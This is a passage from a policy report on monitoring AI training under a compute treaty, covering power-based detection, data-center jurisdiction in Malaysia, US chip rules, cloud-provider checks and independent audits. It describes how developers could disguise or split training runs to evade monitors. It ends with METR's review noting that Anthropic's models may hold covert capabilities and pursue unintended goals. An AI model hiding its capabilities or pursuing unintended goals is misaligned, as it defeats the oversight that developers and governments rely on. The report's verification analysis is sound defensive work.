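Power sensors have advanced the most since these studies. They appeal to inspectors because they sit outside the chips, where the operator's software can't change the readings. Training also has a recognizable power pattern. The chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this rhythm in simulated readings from a whole data center. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with only two meter readings a second. It analyzed five minutes of data at a time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data center that never trained a large model would set off about three false alarms a day.

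The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Over a full day, their method still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93–267% more computation to produce an equally good model. However, other computing work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on readings from a real data center.

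*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitoring method on real hardware, but on only one chip, an Nvidia H200. A sensor clamped around the chip's power supply recorded the current during the kinds of work the operator had declared, and software flagged anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, a hall with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the authority would need a way to combine the signals before sending anyone to investigate.

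The result also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the system raises constant alarms, so inspectors will notice. Other errors in the recording can make the system miss training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. The model in the experiment had 168 million parameters, and the Toronto model had about 600 times as many.

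Kimpson describes two other laboratory studies from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electric current with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to their software. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using the chips' own readings. Detection fell sharply against some disguised workloads, to 43% in the worst case.

Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format and the data, so two very different amounts of work can draw the same power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this problem on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The share can exceed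 100% because some formats run faster than others. An actual test hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, along with other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

The Toronto developer's chips could perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 29 days at full speed. If the same percentages applied to them, about 1.5 × 10^24 operations could be hidden even in the best case, nearly half as many as in the declared run. That uncertainty might be acceptable under a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it would be too large for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24.

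### What a FLOP count leaves out

A government can accurately count the computation done within its borders and still miss the full size of a training run. If a developer split a run of 10^25 FLOP evenly across three countries, each government would see only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The governments would learn the total only if the developer had to declare it or if they compared their records.

Training a finished model further also uses computation, often for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. New York's definition adds this computation to the original total. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider, but generally only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Smaller modifications can still change what a model will do. Baker and colleagues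 exclude small-scale computation from their study, partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement error.

A fixed threshold also catches fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose serious risks in the future and may need further legislation. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, giving it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all of that model's training.

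Tests of what a model can do avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how the developer built the model. But existing tests are limited, as Baker and colleagues point out. And a government can test only the models it knows about, usually after training is over.

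## Exercising authority over data centers run by foreign companies

An audit of the Toronto run needs records from three countries. The chips are in a data hall in Malaysia, the American cloud company may keep its contracts and scheduler logs in the United States, and the developer has its training logs in Canada. Malaysia would be accountable to a treaty body for what happens in the hall, but it could demand only some of these records itself.

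### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a government's authority to make rules and apply them. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) applies both principles to data centers and points out that several governments can have valid claims over the same one. Malaysia has a territorial claim over the hall and everything in it, the United States has a nationality claim over the operator, and Canada has one over the developer.

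These claims can conflict. If Malaysian law required the operator to reveal a customer's data and American law forbade it, the operator would have to break one of the two laws.

A valid claim also doesn't guarantee control. The United States can order an American company to cut off a customer in Johor, and the company will probably obey, because American courts can reach its executives and bank accounts. But American agents need Malaysia's consent to enter the data center. Malaysia can send in its own inspectors, but it can't make an engineer in Seattle answer questions. According to Richardson and colleagues, control depends on a government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

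### What a right of entry is worth

A recent Malaysian case shows how little an inspector may learn from a visit. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, as Tan (2026) notes in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. It was a tenant in the data center, which belonged to YTL, a Malaysian group.

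Malaysian officials had visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied, and the trade ministry called these visits part of its regular monitoring (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry also knew that Speedmatrix imported its own servers and chips and installed them in rented halls. An inspector can count those servers and read their labels, but can't tell by looking whether Alibaba or a Malaysian bank is using them.

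Officials need the operator's records to identify the customer and its work. Cloud companies often manage many sites through central systems, so the customer accounts, invoices and scheduler logs may be on servers in another country. Head office may be able to cut off access to them for staff at the local subsidiary.

Officials may also need encryption keys. Many cloud services let customers hold their own keys, in which case even the operator can't read the stored data. Officials who seized a server could find its disk unreadable, and unplugging the machine would erase its working memory, including any model weights held there.

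The staff on site may not be much help either. Technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, but the engineers who know which jobs the chips ran may work abroad and can decline to be interviewed.

The host government can still put strong pressure on the company by fining its local subsidiary, refusing future permits or closing the data hall. But closing a hall to learn one customer's name would also stop every other customer's work there, and it would end a suspicious training run without revealing its purpose.

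A government needs a law to use even these powers. On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use." AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government was considering such a law and wanted companies planning data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs.

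### How much of the world's capacity foreign companies run

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common foreign operators are outside the United States. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, searched by hand where the answer was unclear, and reviewed all the data themselves. By the third quarter of that year they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there.

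| Operator's home country | All projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The Chinese figures include projects in China. American companies run a modest share of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, which suggests that they run many of the largest sites.

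Because some operators are unidentified, the American share by value could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for 75% of the value (48 ÷ 64).

The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power because most projects don't publish how many chips they have. Many don't publish a full budget either, and construction costs differ between countries. Some governments deliberately underreport their projects, and the gaps are especially large for China. The search question may also have favored government-backed projects over ordinary commercial ones. The data end before the large Gulf projects announced in 2025.

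A foreign operator's home state may also gain less than the figures suggest. The researchers' starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which is mainly a colocation company, so it wouldn't have its tenants' logs.

Where operators are known, they often come from a single foreign country. American companies accounted for all the investment linked to American or Chinese operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies accounted for all of it in eight. Chinese operators were concentrated in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. A treaty that relied on the operators' home governments would therefore depend heavily on the American government in some countries and on the Chinese government in others.

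### The American rule of November 2026

For years the United States made little use of its power over rented chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data center could therefore rent chips to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips would have required a license.

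The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that exception on November 19, 2026. It issued an interim final rule, so the change took effect immediately, but it is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two main license requirements.

One rule requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

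The other depends on the destination. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

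The rule adds up the chips at linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network, operating as a unified whole. If an operator rents 200 H100s to a Chinese customer in each of four halls, the chips in each hall have a TPP of about 3.2 million, well below the threshold. If the halls are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the rule applies. A customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators. The customer would then have 33 million TPP in total, but each operator would be below the threshold, and the operators might not know about one another.

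The license requirement can also apply after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wanted to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company, it would need an American license to do so. Data centers that were already providing that much compute to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may face restrictions on future chip supplies. Commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

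In this example, the American rule applies because the chips contain American technology. The company and the building are both Malaysian, so the United States cannot base its claim on territory or ordinary nationality. In practice, much of the rule's force comes from the risk that an operator that ignores it will be unable to buy its next generation of chips.

Operators must also investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. These investigations could produce some of the information a treaty would need. But the license requirement applies when a party has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, yet a front company with convincing papers might still pass the operator's checks.

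The rule is a poor substitute for general monitoring of AI training. The 10,000 H100s in the Toronto example have a combined TPP of 158 million, which is 13 times the threshold. The customer requirement still would not apply, because the developer is Canadian. An operator can also comply without reporting what its customers train.

### How host countries responded

On November 18, Johari told Malaysian data centers to comply with the American rule. His ministry was still asking the US Embassy and trade representatives for official details at the time, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia planned to inform all 117 approved data-center projects once it had those details. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have been the best source for them, because it stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing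 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

The Malaysian government also changed its approach to Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the day after Johari doubted that any law applied, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the companies' chips had left the country. By November 18 an investigation was under way, but Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes him asking for the shipping manifests before the government accused anyone. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that on November 30 the government urged Nvidia,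 a California company, to be transparent about Megaspeed and so help explain what had happened to chips that were supposed to be in Malaysia.

The United States had meanwhile put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centers not to host the listed companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a large data-center company, had cut ties with Speedmatrix by December 3. Malaysia had only issued advice, and the article links DayOne's decision to the American blacklisting.

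Singapore is affected both as a destination for chips and as the legal home of Megaspeed. In mid-November, Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Such cooperation would help Malaysia because Singapore can demand the parent company's corporate records, while a Malaysian ministry can only request them.

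In Thailand the immediate concern was cost. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators there. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If China barred its companies from answering foreign operators' questions about ownership, operators in Malaysia would have to choose between losing their Chinese customers and risking their chip supply.

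The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. US officials might mistake a government that can't see what the foreign companies it hosts are doing for one that tolerates evasion.

### What Kuala Lumpur knows and what Washington knows

Malaysia's investment agency tracks approved projects, 55 of which were operating in November, and has some information about tenants. When the United States blacklisted PT Megaspeed International, which Tan identifies as an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the ministry used the agency's records to state that the company was neither an operator nor a tenant of a data center in Malaysia.

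| Question about a Malaysian site | Kuala Lumpur | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it, and who owns the building? | Project approvals, company and land records | Satellite images, public records |
| Who is the tenant? | Some investment-agency records | License files, if the tenant needed a license |
| Which chips arrived? | Customs declarations | Export licenses; reports on shipments to American companies |
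| Are the chips still there? | Can send inspectors | Needs Malaysia's consent to enter |
| Who rents them? | Has to ask the operator | Can compel an American operator; license files for some Chinese customers |
| What do they compute? | No routine record | No routine record |

What each government can learn about a data center therefore depends mainly on who runs it. If the operator is American, the US government can probably learn more about the chips and customers, while the Malaysian government knows more about the building. If the operator is Malaysian, the US government should get a license file for each new shipment under the new rule, but it may know little about chips that arrived before November 2026 and have since changed hands.

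The United States has no general duty to share these files with Malaysia, nor does Malaysia have a general duty to tell the United States what its inspectors find. A refusal by Malaysia might count against it, though, when the United States reviews the next license application. Each government has information the other needs, so they have some reason to make an agreement.

### Embassies for data, and campuses with two governments

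Some host states deliberately give up part of their control by allowing data embassies, which are servers that belong to another state and have legal protection similar to an embassy's. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, to store backup copies of important government records. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission.

A large training cluster with the same status as Estonia's backups would be a concern for an AI treaty, though the backups themselves are not. The cluster would be on the host's territory, use the host's electricity and possibly appear in its register, but the host's inspectors would have no right to enter.

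Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial data centers. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government. An extended hub would be run by a company under a foreign country's law, based on an agreement between that country and Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's court orders.

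Such a law could solve one problem for an AI treaty by making clear whose courts can demand the data. But it could also make monitoring worse if the foreign state had not joined the treaty. Saudi Arabia would then have promised to report on chips while giving legal power over the records to a country with no such duty. A treaty could prevent this by letting members grant special status only if the foreign state accepts the same declarations and inspections.

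The United Arab Emirates made a different arrangement with the United States, announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies would operate its data centers. The UAE also promised to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against chip diversion. If the 5 GW includes cooling and other overheads, the finished campus could power roughly 3 million H100s, more than a third of what all countries other than the United States and China appear to have now, combined.

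The UAE would control the land and power supply on that campus, while the United States would control the chip exports and have authority over the American operators, so either could obstruct the other. The published commitments focus on keeping the chips away from third countries, so a treaty would need separate terms on who reports training runs and who admits international inspectors.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud or communications provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" if an American court issues a valid warrant or order, even if the data are stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that China also has laws requiring its companies to comply with government requests wherever the data are. A host state that requires records to stay in the country may therefore still be unable to keep them from the operator's home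 government.

The act is of limited use for routine monitoring because it works through individual legal orders, mainly in criminal investigations, and does not require companies to report regularly to the US government on their computing. It does allow the United States to make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, but both cover serious crimes, so a missing treaty declaration would probably not qualify.

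Without such an agreement, American law generally bars providers from giving the content of customers' communications directly to a foreign government. Invoices and logs of chip use probably do not count as content, so an American operator could often share them with Malaysia voluntarily. Malaysia could make sharing them a condition of doing business there.

### What a host can demand, and what it costs

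Any such condition could reduce investment in the host country. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion in data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Harith Mustaffa, 2026). Projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. Even before the American rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia had stopped. Investors were reacting to the prospect of controls without knowing what they would contain, so part of the loss may have come from uncertainty rather than monitoring itself.

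License conditions are probably the best place to start. A host government could require every operator to declare its chips by serial number, name any customer that rents more than a certain number of them, and appoint a local manager with the authority to retrieve logs. The government has the most influence before a site opens, when the company still needs its approval. Malaysia still has that chance with the 62 projects it has approved that are not yet operating. It would have to change the terms for the 55 already running, which could lead to lawsuits and discourage other investors. The main drawback is that a developer may choose a neighboring country with looser rules, though governments in the region could reduce that risk by adopting the same conditions.

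The United States has used licensing in a similar way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way to approve trusted foreign data centers in advance. Approval gives an operator easier access to chips, and the licensing government can ask for information in return. A host government could also offer faster permits or power connections in exchange for information.

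Keeping records in the country would help when companies store their logs abroad. 10,000 chips each producing one 100-byte record a minute would generate about 1.4 GB a day, or half a terabyte a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. But the records could reveal a developer's methods and would be an attractive target for hackers. Operators might agree to keep a sealed, encrypted copy in the country if officials could open it only during an audit. Inspectors would still have to check the copy against power readings, as in any other audit.

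Resident inspectors could watch for servers leaving the building and respond quickly to an alarm. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays, so one post at each of Malaysia's 55 operating sites would require about 275. A government would probably reserve resident inspectors for its largest AI sites. They would learn little about the computation without access to the logs, and operators would worry about having a government employee stationed among their customers' machines.

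The direct cost of inspectors is small compared with the cost of the hardware. Five inspectors paid $100,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, while 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million at 2025 prices. Companies are more likely to object to delays and the loss of confidentiality.

Of these options, only an agreement with the operator's home state reliably gives a host country access to records and staff abroad. For example, Malaysia could inspect chips for the United States, which would in return require American operators to give Malaysia the names of large customers and the relevant logs. Such agreements can be slow, and the CLOUD Act agreement that Britain and the United States signed in 2019 took three years to enter into force. A small host would also have less to offer than Britain, and its partner could stop cooperating after a political dispute.

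### Dividing the duties in a treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a model for basing authority on both territory and nationality. It applies safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. An AI treaty could use similarly broad wording, but it would also have to specify which government submits which records, because several states can meet those criteria for the same data center.

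| Who has the duty | What that government can supply | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Buildings, power, chips on site | Customers and logs abroad; sites with embassy status |
| Operator's home state | Contracts, customer names, scheduler logs | Operators from countries outside the treaty; operators nobody has identified |
| Host and operator's home state | Two accounts to compare | Double counting; gaps where each expects the other to report |

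If only the host had a duty, Malaysia could report the hall and its 10,000 chips accurately and still miss the Toronto run. But placing the duty on the host has the advantage that every site has a host, even when nobody knows who operates the site.

If the duty fell only on the operator's home state, the American government could obtain the contract and the logs, but coverage would depend on which states joined. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American and Chinese companies together run projects with 53% of the investment value. Even if both governments reported perfectly, someone else would have to report the other 47%, most of which has no identified operator.

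The treaty would also have to define a company's home country. If that were the country where the company is registered, a company could move its duties to a lenient country by setting up a subsidiary there. The American rule avoids part of this problem by using the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters, but somebody has to trace the ownership, and two governments may reach different conclusions.

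Giving duties to both states would let the treaty body compare their reports. For the Toronto run, Malaysia would declare the hall and the chips, and the United States would declare the rental and supply the logs. Canada, the developer's home state, would declare the model and the training data. If all three used the same site number and run identifier, the treaty body wouldn't count the chips or the FLOP twice. If Malaysia reported 10,000 chips and the United States reported a contract for 8,000, the treaty body would know to ask about the other 2,000.

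Governments that share reporting duties need a rule for what happens when one of them fails to report. In shipping, the country whose flag a ship flies has the main duty to enforce safety rules on board, but some flag states check very little, so port states can inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. Similarly, an AI treaty could require the host country to order the operator to suspend the customer's access to the chips if the operator's home state didn't deliver the logs within, say, 30 days. This would work even for operators from countries outside the treaty, but the host government would have to interrupt a paying customer's work at a company whose investment it had spent years trying to attract.

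## Delegating the work to cloud providers and private auditors

A ministry that can't read the scheduler logs of a 10,000-chip training run could ask the cloud provider to read them. The American cloud company in the Toronto example already employs people who can, because it has to bill the developer and keep the machines running. Governments use private companies this way in other industries. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines keep passenger records and turn some people away at the gate. A government could also make the developer hire a private auditor to check what the cloud company can't see, such as the developer's data and safety tests.

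### What a cloud provider could do

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep records for regulators, verify what their customers are doing, protect the models on their machines from theft, and enforce the rules by restricting access to chips. Before renting out the 10,000 chips, the operator would run know-your-customer checks on the Toronto developer. During the month, it would compare the developer's stated purpose with the chips' activity. If the developer had declared a chatbot service but the chips appeared to be training a model, the operator would ask for an explanation. It could then report the developer, reduce its access or close its account.

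A government would deal with fewer companies under this arrangement, because one provider serves many developers and only a few providers have enough chips for the largest runs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the detailed records themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect customers' privacy, but a treaty that required a list of every large run would also need routine reports.

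### What the provider can see without reading the customer's data

Cloud providers already collect much of the information needed for monitoring as part of billing and maintenance. The table is based on work by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several more.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
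| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | False details or a front company |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done | Almost impossible to falsify, but the customer can split the work among providers |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together on one large job | Altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
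| Activity of each chip and its memory | Whether the job is training, and how much computation it uses | Altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | What the model is and what went into it | Providers normally don't collect these |

The bill alone gives an upper limit, which for the Toronto developer is about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Activity records from the chips would make the estimate more accurate.

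A large training run also looks different from most other work. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected one to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet, whereas a chatbot service exchanges messages with its users all day. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing center could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work varies more.

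An error rate of 5% can also cause a lot of trouble when reportable runs are rare. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs that it should report, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20 runs and 99 of the other 1,980 jobs, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. The provider could identify the false flags by asking its customers about the jobs. If it passed all 118 flags to a small ministry instead, the ministry would have to question the customers itself.

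Even if a provider classified every job perfectly, it couldn't infer the training data, the safety tests, what the developer wants the model for, or whether the developer rented the chips for somebody else. The H100's security features might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a job without revealing the rest, but nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

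A developer could also split a training run between providers. If it trained for ten days with each of three companies and carried the weights from one to the next, each would see only a third of the computation. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider could then notice that its customer was working fast enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, and ask why it was leaving after only ten days. The providers would still have to share information to establish that they had each hosted part of the same run.

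### When the provider has a reason to look away

Enforcement costs the provider money. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the Toronto contract is worth about $14 million, and a provider that asks too many questions may lose it to a competitor. This problem is probably manageable if every provider has the same duties and faces a serious penalty for neglecting them.

The problem is worse when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues say these providers and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps operating licenses that a provider could lose. Many of the largest training runs take place under such arrangements,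 so if a government relied on providers alone, its independent evidence would be weakest for the most important runs.

### The US proposal for customer checks

The United States once planned to make customer checks compulsory. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, along with their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large AI training runs, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains. A Malaysian reseller of American cloud services would have had to check its customers too. The reporting requirement would have applied only to training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP, so the Toronto run would have been too small.

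The identity checks covered far more than AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of infrastructure included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name services, which are not used to train models. Critics also said that checking every foreign customer would harm privacy and American competitiveness while doing little to stop cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues preferred to check only customers that use enough computing power to build a frontier model, but to check American customers as well as foreign ones. They also noted that the existing rules did not explicitly let the government make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be dangerous.

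The comment period ended on April 29, 2024. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested on a separate order that President Trump signed in 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. The November 2026 chip rule does require some operators to investigate who owns their customers, but its purpose is to find Chinese and other restricted companies rather than large training runs. A host government that wants general customer checks will therefore have to write its own rules.

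### Private auditors and the Illinois law

An auditor can examine code, data and test results that a cloud provider can't see, provided the developer is required to give access. Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. It became law in July 2026.

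The law uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as New York's registration rule. Each company that meets them must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

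The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on site. These restrictions could make it hard for anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but frontier AI doesn't have an established set of these. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. Because the developer writes the framework, a company with an undemanding one could pass. The audit provisions don't specifically require a count of chips or FLOP.

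The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact trade secrets and some security information. The law also exempts any unredacted reports that officials have from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to have some. The maximum fine for skipping the audit is $1 million the first time, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and $3 million after that.

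Illinois officials have no role in choosing the auditor under these provisions, and the law gives them no explicit power to dismiss one or order a second audit. The law forbids a developer to pay more for a favorable report, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different firm the next year.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

That incentive caused serious trouble in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had hired their own environmental auditors since 1996. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping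 some measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At 240 of the plants, audits continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers chose each auditor at random and paid it a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

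Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the program.

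The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and higher pay together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from each. Some false reporting continued. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries, but they cite similar evidence from finance. In a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, the ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

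A second team can recheck some parts of an AI audit, like a pollution reading, by counting the same servers or reading the same power meter a week later. An auditor's opinion that a developer manages its risks well is harder to recheck, because two honest experts may disagree. AI audits would also cover far fewer companies than pollution audits do. If Illinois had ten developers to audit and repeated a random 20% of the audits, it would check only two a year. Rechecking a few items from every audit would probably work better.

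### What METR could and couldn't conclude

An independent auditor is of little use without enough access. In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of the same company report, each based on a different level of access.

The first dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment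 training.

But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and it wasn't confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. An official who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss how uncertain the agreement was.

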